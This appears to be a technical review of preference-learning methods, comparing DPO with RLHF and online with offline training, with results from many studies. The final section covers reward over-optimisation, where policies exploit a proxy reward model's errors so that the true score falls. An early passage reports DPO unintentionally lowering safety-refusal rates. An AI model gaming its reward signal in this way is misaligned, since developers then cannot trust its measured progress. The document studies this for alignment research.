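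In a safety test, DPO made two chat models less safe, even though the training was meant only to make them refuse unsafe requests. Researchers had the models write two answers to each request and marked refusals as better than compliance. In more than 70% of the pairs, both answers were refusals. After DPO, Llama 3 8B Instruct refused 33.4% of the training requests, down from 74.4%, and Gemma 2B refused 54.8%, down from 80.5%. Refusals fell by similar amounts on requests held back from training.

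Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the least similar answers prevented the fall in refusal rates. Adding a supervised fine-tuning term to the loss also prevented it, but raised refusal rates less. The models had written all of these answers, so training on a model's own answers isn't enough to prevent displacement. The experiment didn't include an RLHF model trained on the same pairs, so it can't show whether RLHF would have avoided the problem.

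A fall in the probability of chosen answers is not necessarily a problem. Song and colleagues show that if a dataset contains only mediocre answers, a good policy should make both answers in a pair less likely and move towards better ones inferred from the comparisons. RLHF can lower the probability of chosen answers for the same reason. Razin and colleagues also accept that displacement is probably often harmless in general chat training, given how well DPO has worked there. It is most worrying when the two answers are nearly the same and the most likely alternative is much worse, as with a pair of refusals.

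### When one of the networks is too limited

Shi, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, develop a theory of the conditions about what each network can represent. They assume unlimited data and training that finds the exact minimum, and they judge each final policy by the RLHF objective, calculated with people's true scores. A network is adequate if some setting of its weights represents its target exactly. For the reward model the target is people's true scores, and for the policy it is the ideal policy.

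| | Reward model adequate | Reward model too limited |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy adequate** | DPO and RLHF equally good | DPO at least as good |
| **Policy too limited** | RLHF at least as good | Either can be better |

When both networks are adequate, both methods find the ideal policy and the original proof holds.

If the reward model can represent the true scores but the policy network is too limited to represent the best policy, RLHF learns the true scores and then searches for the highest-scoring policy the network can represent. DPO searches for the policy whose implicit reward best predicts people's preferences, which may be a different policy. Shi and colleagues construct a case in which DPO does strictly worse than RLHF, and online DPO does no better, even with a sampling method designed to bring it close to the RLHF objective.

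If only the reward model is too limited, RLHF optimises faulty scores. DPO skips that step and can still find the ideal policy.

When the reward model and the policy are both too limited, which method does better depends on what each network can represent. If the reward model can represent exactly the same scores as the policy's implicit reward, RLHF and offline DPO are equally good, and online DPO can beat both. If one network can represent more than the other, either DPO or RLHF can do better, and even a more expressive reward model does not guarantee that RLHF will.

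Which case is most realistic depends partly on what the networks have to learn. A reward model scores a finished answer, while a policy has to choose every token in light of all the ways the answer might continue. The policy's ideal probabilities therefore depend on the reference model's probabilities as well as people's scores. Shi and colleagues conclude that a policy is more likely than a reward model of the same size to be too limited to learn what it needs to, which favours RLHF. But developers often use reward models that are smaller than the policy. InstructGPT's reward model had 6 billion parameters, while its largest policy had 175 billion.

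The team checked the predictions with GPT-2-large, using an existing harmlessness-scoring model as the source of true scores. They limited the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and limited the reward model by training only its last block and output layer. RLHF beat online DPO when only the policy was limited, and lost when only the reward model was. It also lost when both were limited, probably because the reward model was the weaker of the two. The results fit the theory, but the team imposed the limitations, so the experiment does not show which limitation affects a normal training run.

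They also use the theory to explain earlier studies, with mixed success. They attribute DPO's win in the 2023 film-review test to PPO's weak reward model. But PPO also lost there when it trained on the true scores instead of the reward model's.

### Learning from a limited number of comparisons

Shi and colleagues then drop the assumption of unlimited data. They suppose that $d$ features describe an answer but only $k$ of them affect how much people like it. With $n$ comparisons, a reward model's average squared error can shrink in proportion to $k \log d / n$, while the error in DPO's implicit reward shrinks only in proportion to $d/n$. DPO can't exclude irrelevant features as easily as a reward model can, because its target also depends on the reference model's output probabilities, which may involve all the features.

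With 1,000 features, 10 of which matter, and 10,000 comparisons, $d/n$ is 0.1 and $k \log d / n$ is about 0.007, leaving constants aside. That would be a fourteenfold advantage for the reward model, though it shrinks if more features matter. The paper cites an experiment in which 4.2% to 7.5% of features were enough for a good reward model. At those rates, $k \log d / n$ would be 0.03 to 0.05.

The advantage also depends on how the reward model is trained. Reaching 0.007 requires searching for the best small set of features, which is impractical when there are many features. A faster method is guaranteed only to reach $\sqrt{k \log d / n}$, or about 0.08, barely better than DPO's 0.1. The proof that DPO cannot beat $d/n$ also applies only once $n$ is roughly as large as $d^2$, which here means a million comparisons. At that point the faster method's guarantee is 0.008, which is worse than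 DPO's 0.001. The faster method may do better than its guarantee, but the theorem establishes a clear advantage only for the impractical search. Developers don't normally train reward models in either way, and the proof covers only two-token answers.

Learning people's preferences first may take fewer comparisons if those preferences are simpler than the policy that best satisfies them. That general idea is more plausible than the size of the advantage.

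### How often each pair appears

A limited policy also makes DPO sensitive to which answers people happened to compare. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that DPO fits the implicit reward closest to people's true scores among those the policy can express. Pairs that appear more often in the dataset count for more in measuring closeness, so their frequency can determine the result unless an exact match exists.

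Their example has three answers with true scores of 2, 3 and 1. The policy has a single adjustable number, $\theta$, and gives the answers probabilities in proportion to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. It therefore can't make answer 1 more likely without making answer 2, the best one, less likely. Suppose that nearly all the comparisons are between answers 1 and 3, with just enough others for a reward model to learn all three scores. The paper proves its result for large values of $\beta$, but the effect is easier to see when $\beta$ is 1:

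| | Answer 1 (score 2) | Answer 2 (score 3) | Answer 3 (score 1) | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 33% | 33% | 33% | 2.00 |
| After DPO | 67% | 9% | 24% | 1.85 |
| After RLHF | 9% | 66% | 25% | 2.42 |

DPO makes answer 1 more likely because people prefer it to answer 3, and answer 2 becomes less likely as a side effect. The policy ends up worse than the reference model, even with unlimited data, perfect training and a reference model that gives every answer an equal chance. If most comparisons had been between answers 1 and 2, DPO would have improved the policy.

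Even a network with billions of weights has far fewer weights than there are possible answers, so some mismatch is almost certain. The example uses a policy with only one number, so it doesn't show how large that mismatch is in practice.

The proposed repair, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable number to the implicit reward of every answer in the training set. These numbers can account for the parts of people's scores that the policy cannot represent. A penalty limits how much they can change the policy that RLHF would produce.

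The team trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. The original model answered 25.4% correctly, the DPO model 27.1% and the AuxDPO model 39.3%. When they trained on preference pairs made from MMLU-Pro questions instead, DPO reached 46.6% and AuxDPO 52.0% on the remaining questions. AuxDPO also did better than DPO with two smaller models. The team did not train an RLHF model, so these results don't show whether AuxDPO comes closer than DPO to RLHF's result.

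### A disputed condition on the reference model

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* that a different condition fails. In their view, the two methods are equivalent only if RLHF's ideal policy gives a higher probability to the answer people preferred than to the one they rejected.

RLHF's ideal policy may still make the rejected answer more likely than the chosen one if the reference model strongly favours it. Suppose the reference model makes the rejected answer about 150 times as likely, people score the chosen answer 0.3 higher, and $\beta$ is 0.1. The ideal policy multiplies the chosen answer's odds against the rejected one by about 20. The rejected answer is therefore still about seven times as likely, which is the correct result under the RLHF objective.

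In an appendix, Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the algebra behind DPO works whether or not the condition holds. They say the methods differ because the DPO loss keeps falling as the policy's preference for the chosen answer grows without limit, while RLHF's ideal preference is finite. But the loss keeps falling only if people would choose the same answer every time. If they sometimes choose the other one, as in the Bradley-Terry model, too strong a preference increases the loss, and the loss is lowest at RLHF's ideal policy, even when that policy favours the rejected answer. If people never vary, no finite preference minimises the DPO loss, even when the condition holds. So the condition doesn't seem to determine whether the methods are equivalent.

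The team found that 45.5% of the pairs in a dataset based on UltraFeedback failed their condition with Llama 3 8B Instruct as the reference model. The average improvement that people's scores could justify was tiny compared with the differences between the reference model's log-probabilities for the two answers, so the test mostly measured whether the model already gave the chosen answer a higher probability. Long answers tend to have low probabilities however good they are, so the failure rate is less alarming than it looks.

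The paper is more convincing about a weakness that DPO shares with RLHF. Both methods measure improvement relative to the reference model, so a policy can do well under either method and still favour the worse answer. To fix this, the paper proposes constrained preference optimisation (CPO), which adds a term to the RLHF objective that rewards the policy for favouring chosen answers. In practice, the two answers need a larger margin between them before the DPO loss becomes small.

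With an ordinary reference model, CPO scored 26.6% on AlpacaEval 2 after length correction and DPO scored 25.1%. On Arena-Hard, CPO scored 32.6% and DPO 28.9%. The researchers then damaged the reference model by fine-tuning it on rejected answers from 20%, 30% or 40% of the data. DPO's length-corrected scores fell to between 15% and 17%, while CPO's stayed between 24% and 28%. A developer using DPO therefore has good reason to start from a sound model. But CPO aims at a different result from both DPO and RLHF, so its success does not show that DPO fails to achieve what RLHF aims for. Here too, the researchers did not train an RLHF model for comparison.

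### Testing the theory against real models

The theory's clearest prediction is that RLHF should do at least as well as DPO when its reward is accurate and the policy is limited, but the theory doesn't predict the size of any advantage. Researchers also can't check directly whether a real policy is too limited, because they don't know people's true scores for every answer or the ideal policy those scores would imply.

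Tasks with checkable answers offer a rough test because their reward is exact, but the results are mixed. In the mathematics experiments by Lanchantin and colleagues, online DPO did as well as GRPO, which suggests that any limits on the policy do little to worsen DPO's results. In the programming experiments by Xu and colleagues, PPO was far ahead of iterative DPO, and its lead was largest with the largest model. If a limited policy were the main cause, the lead would probably have shrunk as the model grew. Iterative DPO also trained on far fewer new programs than PPO did, a difference the theory leaves out because it assumes unlimited data.

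The theorems also describe the result of training to the exact minimum, but developers usually stop DPO after one to three passes through the data. In the experiments by He and colleagues, DPO's win rate peaked and then fell while the model was still getting better at predicting people's verdicts. When training stops early, the stopping point can matter more than the location of the minimum. The theorems measure success by the RLHF objective, which penalises moving away from the reference model, whereas a win rate includes no such penalty. A policy could therefore do better on the shared objective and still lose when a judge compares its answers with another model's.

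## Whether the gap comes from training on the model's own answers

Most comparisons of DPO with RLHF change both the loss and the source of the training answers. If RLHF's lead comes mainly from training on answers the model has just written, a developer could get the same benefit by running DPO online.

### Why stored answers become less relevant

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, describe two ways a fixed dataset can fail to match the model being trained (the policy). The stored answers often come from another model, so they may differ from the policy's own answers from the start. Supervised fine-tuning on the stored answers reduces that mismatch. But the policy then changes during training while the dataset stays the same, so a second mismatch grows.

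This can happen quickly because an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If each token of a 200-token answer became 10% less likely, the whole answer would become more than a billion times less likely. DPO would go on adjusting the odds between two answers that the model almost never writes, and the answers it does write would improve only if this training generalised to them.

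Guo and colleagues compared offline and online DPO on summarisation using PaLM 2-XS, a small Google model. Offline DPO's win rate over the starting model fell sharply after about 3,500 training steps, while online DPO's kept rising and overtook it after about 4,000.

Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, calculate how much new answers can help under ideal conditions. Their number $C$ is larger when the sampled answers are less informative about the target policy. To reduce the error to $\varepsilon$, a method that samples only from the starting model needs about $C/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons in the worst case. Online DPO needs about $C \log(1/\varepsilon)$, because each round brings the policy closer to the target and makes the next round's answers more informative. For an error of 0.01, the first method needs about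 $10{,}000\,C$ comparisons and online DPO about $4.6\,C$, ignoring constant factors.

The proof assumes that the policy is of a simple type and that the verdicts on every new answer reflect people's true preferences. In practice, the verdicts usually come from a reward model, which may have been trained on the same pairs that offline DPO uses. In that case, it is less obvious why new answers should help.

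### The same loss with old and new answers

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested that case in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*. They used identity preference optimisation (IPO), a method related to DPO whose loss pushes the difference between two answers' log-ratios towards a fixed target. They applied this loss offline to stored pairs of answers and online to pairs that the current policy had just written.

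To provide a ground truth, the team trained a "golden" preference model with 11 billion parameters and used it to relabel every stored pair. The offline version trained directly on the relabelled pairs. For the online version, the team used those pairs to train a smaller preference model, with 770 million parameters, which then labelled the new answers. The policies were the same size. Neither version received the golden model's labels for anything but the stored pairs.

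The golden model then compared each policy's answers to 2,048 prompts with those of a strong fixed baseline. Tang and colleagues plotted the win rates against KL divergence from the starting model on four datasets: Reddit summaries, Anthropic's helpfulness conversations, Anthropic's harmlessness conversations, and Chatbot Arena votes.

Both versions improved at first and then got worse as they moved further away, as is usual with over-optimisation. At the same divergence, the online version generally had a higher win rate. It also reached a higher peak on all four datasets, though its lead was small on harmlessness and Chatbot Arena. Poor tuning of the offline version probably doesn't explain the gap, because the team tried different learning rates, regularisation and training lengths for that version but ran the online version with a single set of values, tuned for summarisation in earlier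 work.

### Five possible explanations

Online training's wider variety of answers did not fully explain its advantage on most of the datasets Tang and colleagues tested. They saved every pair of answers from an online run, shuffled the pairs and used them as an offline dataset. In their original order, the pairs would have reproduced the online run. After shuffling, they gave results little better than the ordinary stored pairs did, except on Chatbot Arena, where the results came close to those of online training. Light shuffling did no harm, so the answers could be slightly out of date.

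Better answers alone did not fix the offline version either. The team generated both answers in every pair with the final online policy and used the golden model to label them. Offline training on these pairs barely improved the starting model. In another test, pairs worked better when at least one answer came from the starting model. A bigger difference between the two answers did not help by itself, which counts against the simplest form of the delta learning hypothesis.

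The online policies wrote better answers than the offline ones but were worse at classifying pairs of answers. Judged by their implicit rewards, offline policies identified the golden model's choice in 60% to 70% of the stored pairs, while online policies did so in slightly under 50%, no better than guessing. Separate preference models were more accurate than either, at 70% to 90% on their training data, and this may have helped the online version. Among the offline runs, policies that classified pairs more accurately did not write noticeably better answers.

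The chosen answers in the stored pairs became less likely in all the runs, most sharply in offline training. This effect, called likelihood displacement, can shift probability to poor answers outside the stored pairs, which helps explain how a model can rank answers well but write badly.

Losses such as IPO and DPO also make rejected answers less likely, and this contrast between the two answers might itself have caused the gap. The team therefore tried a loss that only fine-tunes the model on the better answer of each pair. The online version still did better on two of three datasets, with little difference on Chatbot Arena. But with this loss, the shuffled online answers worked about as well as live ones, so variety explains more of the gap here than it did with IPO.

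Finally, the team tried larger policies, with 3 billion and 11 billion parameters. The gap between online and offline training narrowed only slowly as the policies grew. These models are far smaller than today's best, and the trend is too weak to show whether the gap would close at larger sizes.

IPO's ideal policy also depends on which answers people compare. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) shows that IPO favours answers with a high average win rate against the answers in the dataset. Suppose people prefer answer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60% of the time, and B to C 90% of the time. If all three are equally common in the dataset, B has the highest average win rate, at 60% against 57% for A, counting a comparison of an answer with itself as 50%. With a neutral reference model, IPO then makes B the most likely answer, although A beats both of the others.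 If 80% of the sampled answers are A and 10% each are B and C, A has the highest average instead, at 52% against 46% for B.

DPO's ideal policy does not depend on the sampling in this way if preferences fit the Bradley-Terry model. Part of the gap that Tang and colleagues measured may therefore be specific to IPO, but other experiments have found a similar gap with DPO.

### Human ratings of online DPO

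Guo and colleagues trained PaLM 2-XS with offline DPO on existing human comparisons. For online DPO, the model wrote two answers to each prompt, and the much larger PaLM 2-L chose between them. Human raters then compared the results and scored each answer from 1 to 5.

| Task | Preferred online DPO | Tie | Preferred offline DPO | Online DPO score | Offline DPO score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarisation | 63.7% | 28.6% | 7.7% | 3.95 | 3.46 |
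| Helpfulness | 58.6% | 21.2% | 20.2% | 4.08 | 3.44 |
| Harmlessness | 60.3% | 35.9% | 3.8% | 4.41 | 3.57 |

The raters also compared summaries from four models at once. They chose the online DPO summary as the best 58% of the time, the offline DPO summary 7%, the RLHF summary 6% and the summary from reinforcement learning from AI feedback 3%. The rest were ties. Online DPO wrote longer summaries, but raters also scored it higher among summaries of similar length.

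These large leads come from both the new answers and PaLM 2-L's verdicts, which added information that the human dataset lacked. New answers are of little use if the verdicts on them are poor. When PaLM 2-XS itself chose between the answers, Google's Gemini Pro preferred online DPO's summaries to offline DPO's only 36% of the time. That figure rose to 47% with the next larger annotator and 82% with PaLM 2-L. With PaLM 2-XS as the annotator, human raters scored offline DPO at 3.46, online DPO at 3.41 and RLHF at 3.38.

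A smaller experiment in the same study compares DPO with reinforcement learning more directly. Guo and colleagues ran online DPO with the reward model they had used for reinforcement learning from AI feedback. Both methods therefore trained on new answers scored by the same model, and online DPO did better in this test.

### When new answers help most

Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) report in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* that the benefit of training on the model's own answers depends on how often the starting model already writes the best ones. They showed this with artificial tasks where only an answer's length mattered. In one, shorter answers were always better, but the starting model rarely wrote very short ones. PPO learned faster and did better there when it trained on more recent answers. In another, the best length was the dataset's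 average, which the model already produced often, and the age of the answers made hardly any difference.

Tajwar and colleagues also compared loss functions on these tasks. When the best answers were rare, online DPO learned faster than PPO and ended with a better policy than either PPO or offline DPO. When they were common, all the methods did about equally well. The team suggests that contrasting a good answer directly with a bad one gives a stronger and less noisy signal, but cautions that online DPO will not always beat PPO. A reward based on length is also much simpler than people's preferences.

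Their finding could help explain why offline DPO sometimes performs as well as RLHF. A well-prepared starting model may already write good answers fairly often, so DPO only has to make them more common. In the experiments by He and colleagues, offline DPO did best while the trained model was still close to the reference model.

Developers can also have the model write its own training answers once, before DPO begins. *OffSeeker* (2026) describes this approach for agents that carry out research tasks. The fine-tuned model attempted each task several times, and the developers paired its two best attempts with its two worst, which gave about 21,000 pairs after filtering. *CroCo* (2026) compares training on the model's own answers with training on another model's. EuroLLM-9B, a multilingual model, won in 10 of 14 settings after DPO on its own answers. With answers from the 3-billion-parameter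 Aya model, its gains were at most 1.7 points and often close to zero or slightly negative. The paper attributes the difference to who wrote the answers rather than to their quality, but Aya is a third of EuroLLM's size, so weaker answers may have contributed.

Sampling the training answers once from the starting model removes the initial mismatch between those answers and the model's own, but not the mismatch that grows during training. Lanchantin and colleagues built their offline DPO dataset this way, and offline DPO still fell well behind GRPO.

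### How recent the answers need to be

The same study's semi-online versions of DPO gave new weights less often to the model that wrote the answers. GPT-4o judged the two chat tests in this table.

| Training | Updates between refreshes | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | Never refreshed | 53.7% | 36.4% | 38.3% | 38.2 |
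| Semi-online DPO | 100 | 58.9% | 39.3% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Semi-online DPO | 10 | 57.2% | 39.4% | 59.4% | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO | 5 | Not reported | Not reported | 60.7% | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 1 | 58.7% | 39.6% | 60.1% | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 1 | 58.1% | 38.8% | 55.0% | 54.3 |

In mathematics, refreshing the answers every 100 updates worked as well as refreshing them after every update, which fits Tang and colleagues' finding that light shuffling did no harm. Chat was more sensitive to how often the answers were refreshed. Refreshing every 10 updates matched online DPO on AlpacaEval 2 but scored seven points lower on Arena-Hard, although the difference was under two points when GPT-4 was the judge. Chat training was unstable when the answers were refreshed every 100 updates. The chat runs used only 1,000 prompts, and a full pass took 32 updates, so the model would have trained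 on the same old answers about three times before each refresh.

Online DPO and GRPO finished close together. GPT-4o put online DPO five points ahead on AlpacaEval 2 and GRPO four points ahead on Arena-Hard.

Training on new answers may not account for all of online DPO's gain. In some runs, Lanchantin and colleagues also updated the reference model whenever they updated the model that wrote the answers. When they kept the reference model fixed during training on mathematics, online DPO's answers could become extremely short and its reward fell.

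### Is the dispute about sampling or about the loss?

If online DPO produces answers as good as RLHF's, the original dispute is more about where the training answers come from than about the loss. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) proves that the loss makes no difference in an idealised case. In each round, one developer refits a reward model to all the comparisons so far and then switches to the optimal policy for that reward, while another fits the policy directly with DPO. If both use the same comparisons, can express the same rewards and optimise exactly, they get identical policies every time.

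Experiments have come fairly close to this result. Lanchantin and colleagues found a near-tie between online DPO and GRPO, and He and colleagues found that online DPO and the RLHF algorithms had similar win rates on dialogue. The reverse experiment is to train PPO on fixed answers. *Humanline* (Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh, 2025) cites earlier work in which this offline PPO performed about as well as offline DPO, so PPO seems to have lost its advantage once it could no longer train on its own new answers.

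Some evidence suggests the loss still matters. Xu and colleagues found that iterative DPO trailed PPO, especially in programming, though iterative DPO also trained on far fewer new programs. *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025) argues that losses such as DPO's were designed for fixed datasets and remain poorly adapted to online training. It reports that a method using numerical scores from an AI outperformed both online DPO-type methods and online RLHF.

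One possible weakness of online DPO is that it uses only two of the answers sampled for each prompt, while GRPO uses them all. Lanchantin and colleagues tested this in mathematics by pairing every correct answer with every incorrect one, and found no substantial difference.

*Humanline* also challenges the sampling explanation, because its results suggest that new answers may not be necessary. The team used DPO, GRPO and a third method to train Llama 3 8B Instruct to follow instructions. Online training produced win rates 1.3 to 1.6 times as high as those from offline training. The researchers then changed the offline versions by regularly replacing the reference model with a recent copy of the policy and clipping each token's probability ratio before it entered the loss. With these changes, offline training matched online training and ran up to six times faster.

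Liu and colleagues say this works only if the model gives the stored answers a fairly high probability at the start of training. Tang and colleagues had likewise found that pairs helped most when they were close to what the starting model would write. How likely the model is to write an answer may therefore matter more than whether or when it wrote it. If so, sampling from the current model is a reliable way to get suitable answers, but not the only one.

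### What online DPO gives up

Unlike offline DPO, online DPO needs a judge and a constant supply of new answers. Lanchantin and colleagues used 32 GPUs to train each model and at least eight more to write the answers.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues, in *Data-efficient Online Training for Direct Alignment in LLMs*, cut the computation needed for online training by about two-thirds for three models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Their system selects the questions likely to change the model most and generates answers only for those, without reducing the quality of the results. But developers must also build and maintain the selection step.

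Lanchantin and colleagues often saw DPO training suddenly diverge, and had to adjust the optimiser to prevent it. In mathematics, models trained online or semi-online became much less varied in their choice of words, whether they used DPO or GRPO. In chat, their answers grew longer because the reward model tended to score longer answers higher.

Chen and colleagues show mathematically how two problems can build up when a policy generates its own training answers and then becomes the next reference model. If preferences form a cycle, the policy can keep swinging back and forth. If preferences have a clear order, it can concentrate nearly all its probability on a few answers. Making smaller updates and including some answers from other sources make both problems less likely.

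Online DPO is simpler than PPO because it has no critic, but GRPO has none either. A team that moves from offline to online DPO to match RLHF's outputs needs most of the components that GRPO requires.

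## Whether a separate reward model judges new answers better

RLHF and online DPO often score new answers with a reward model trained on the same preference pairs that offline DPO uses, so their advantage over offline DPO is puzzling. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues point out in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that such a reward model cannot contain more information about people's preferences than the pairs do, and may well contain less. Scoring new answers with it adds no information either.

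A separate reward model could help if it judged unfamiliar answers better than DPO's implicit reward does. In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues had early evidence that DPO models handle unfamiliar material about as well as PPO models, but they thought the question needed a fuller study.

### Is judging easier than writing?

Swamy and colleagues propose that good answers are often easier to recognise than to write. In a maze, for example, a model can judge a finished route just by checking that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, but to produce a route it has to know which way to turn at every junction. DPO's implicit reward adds up the log-ratios of individual tokens, so learning it amounts to learning every turn. RLHF can learn the simple test first and then search for a policy that passes it.

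A reward model is often as large as the policy and could learn something just as complicated, so the argument needs one more assumption. Swamy and colleagues assume that large networks need fewer examples to learn simple rules, citing earlier research on deep learning.

They tested the idea on Reddit summaries with Pythia models, using the DPO loss throughout. In the online version, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, and a reward model trained on the original human comparisons picked the best and worst. One round of this, with no new human judgements, improved even a model already trained with offline DPO.

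The team also tested rival explanations. Nearly tripling the number of posts barely changed the win rate, which counts against the idea that extra examples made training easier. Online training still improved the offline DPO model when all the original training summaries came from a single model, which counts against the idea that reward models make better use of varied data.

Two further experiments were designed to make judging a summary as hard as writing one. In the first, the models wrote two-word summaries, and online DPO raised the win rate by about one point at most. The second scored summaries with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words of a human-written reference summary appear in the same order in the model's summary. Judging by this score requires knowing the reference summary, and a model with that knowledge could write it out. Online training did not improve results in this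 second experiment.

Both results match the prediction, but they could have other explanations. Two-word summaries can't differ much in quality. A reward model without access to the reference summary can't predict ROUGE-L well, so its scores would be unreliable even if judging summaries were easier than writing them.

The theory also predicts that the advantage would disappear with unlimited comparisons, because they would determine every choice the policy has to make. Online DPO led by 10 to 12 points whether the models trained on a small part of the dataset or all of it. Swamy and colleagues infer that even the full dataset is far too small to eliminate the advantage, so this prediction remains untested.

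Work by He and colleagues provides some indirect support. When they trained on increasing shares of the HH-RLHF dialogue data, accuracy at ranking held-out pairs levelled off at about half the dataset, while win rates kept rising well past that point. This would be expected if learning to judge answers takes fewer comparisons than learning to write them. Shi and colleagues constructed a case where it does, in which only a few features of an answer matter.

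How much easier judging answers is than writing them probably depends on the task. For summaries, Swamy and colleagues found that reward models much smaller than the policy picked the best of several answers about as well as larger ones. But *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) reports that a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model had limited success in learning to judge its own answers, and that training the policy with this judge brought no improvement. The main experiments used a 32-billion-parameter judge. Judges of that size worked better when trained on the policy's own answers instead of another model's, so even a strong reward model may need examples similar to what it will score.

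### Accuracy on unfamiliar answers

The most direct test is to train a separate reward model and a DPO model on the same pairs and count how often each ranks new pairs correctly. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) ran this test in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, using three models of 2 to 7 billion parameters. They trained on one of three preference datasets at a time, then tested on held-out pairs from that dataset and on five other datasets.

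On the held-out pairs, the separate reward model and the implicit reward were about equally accurate, and the separate model was more accurate in 52% of the tests. On the other datasets, it was more accurate in over 90%. The differences were modest, with the implicit reward losing 3% in accuracy on average and 7% at most. The implicit reward also did worse when the team changed only the kind of prompt, from Reddit posts to news articles, or only the model that wrote the answers.

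In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) found larger gaps, but not always in the same direction. They trained six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, first on UltraFeedback and then on RewardMATH, a dataset of correct and incorrect mathematical solutions.

| Training data | Test data | Separate reward model | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
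| UltraFeedback | Held-out pairs | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Held-out pairs, reworded or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | Held-out pairs | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | Mathematics from another benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The separate reward model did much better than DPO's implicit reward when the wording changed but the subject stayed the same. When the subject changed from chat to mathematics and code, the implicit reward was ten points more accurate. Neither did much better than guessing when trained on mathematics and tested on chat and code.

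During RLHF, the policy usually writes new answers to prompts like those in the preference data. This is more like a change of wording than a change of subject, so the separate reward model has its advantage on roughly the kind of answers it scores during RLHF. A team that trains a reward model on chat and uses it to score mathematics might not get this advantage.

In *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark that tests reward models on diverse preferences, the implicit reward from an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model trained with DPO also did poorly, ranking 55.4% of pairs correctly. Four separate reward models of similar size ranked between 61.9% and 70.0% correctly, although they were trained on different data.

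Lin and colleagues tested whether better judging leads to better answers. They trained Gemma 2B with DPO on UltraFeedback, then ran two more rounds on newly written answers. The model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 10.1% to 11.1% when its own implicit reward labelled the new pairs, and to 13.9% when a separate reward model did. The reward model had trained on the same UltraFeedback pairs as the DPO model, so extra human data cannot explain the difference.

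### Why an implicit reward depends on wording

A separate reward model calculates its score from the network's internal representation of the whole answer. These representations tend to reflect meaning, so "I agree" and "that's right" should get similar scores. DPO's implicit reward depends instead on the probability of each token in the answer. The probabilities of all possible next tokens sum to one, so making "Yes" more likely can make "Sure" less likely. Training on one phrasing can therefore lower the implicit reward of another with the same meaning.

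Razin and colleagues showed this with prompts that asked whether a model agreed with a statement. They wrote four replies that agreed and four that disagreed, and trained models to prefer agreement. Both kinds of reward ranked the original replies perfectly. On paraphrases, the separate reward model was still right every time, but the implicit reward was right only about 2% of the time, far worse than guessing. Real preference data contains many more phrasings, which probably explains why the gaps in the larger experiments were smaller.

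The team disputes another explanation, that the implicit reward ranks answers badly because the same model also has to learn to write them. They prove that the implicit reward can score every correct answer at least $\delta$ above every incorrect one without the model becoming more than $e^{\delta/\beta}$ times as likely to write a correct answer. With a $\delta$ of 0.5 and a $\beta$ of 0.1, that factor is about 150. A model that started with a one-in-a-billion chance of writing a correct answer could learn to recognise one and still have only about a one-in-seven-million chance of writing it.

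An experiment with Pythia 1B supported this. The task was to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. The implicit reward ranked 99.3% of new pairs correctly, compared with 98.0% for the separate reward model, but the model that supplied the implicit reward couldn't produce a single correct route.

Swamy and colleagues used the difficulty of writing to explain both why DPO models write worse answers than RLHF models and why implicit rewards ranked summaries less accurately. The Hamiltonian-cycle experiment makes the second explanation less convincing, but Razin and colleagues accept that the first could still be right.

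### How far a reward model can be trusted

Even an accurate reward model makes mistakes, and reinforcement learning tends to find answers that the model overrates. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of people. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on most of these pairs, then ran PPO against those models.

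The trained reward models' scores kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. A simple formula described the gold score well:

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$$

Here $d$ measures the distance from the starting model, and $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model and its data. The score peaks when $d = e^{a/b - 1}$. If the formula still held at that distance, the gain would fall to zero when the KL divergence reached about 7.4 times its value at the peak.

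Larger reward models and more comparisons both produced higher gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than guessing. The KL penalty made training settle earlier but did not improve the gold score at a given divergence, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings.

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but it over-optimises too. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on Reddit summaries. They used DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, each with seven values of $\beta$. They then used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

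With all three methods, win rates rose and then fell as the models moved further from the reference model. When the penalty was weak, the best results came after only a quarter of the first pass through the data. The smallest model did worst, while the largest showed little or no decline with IPO. Gao and colleagues' formula also fitted these win rates, but a simple quadratic curve in $d$ did too, so the fit doesn't show that the causes are the same.

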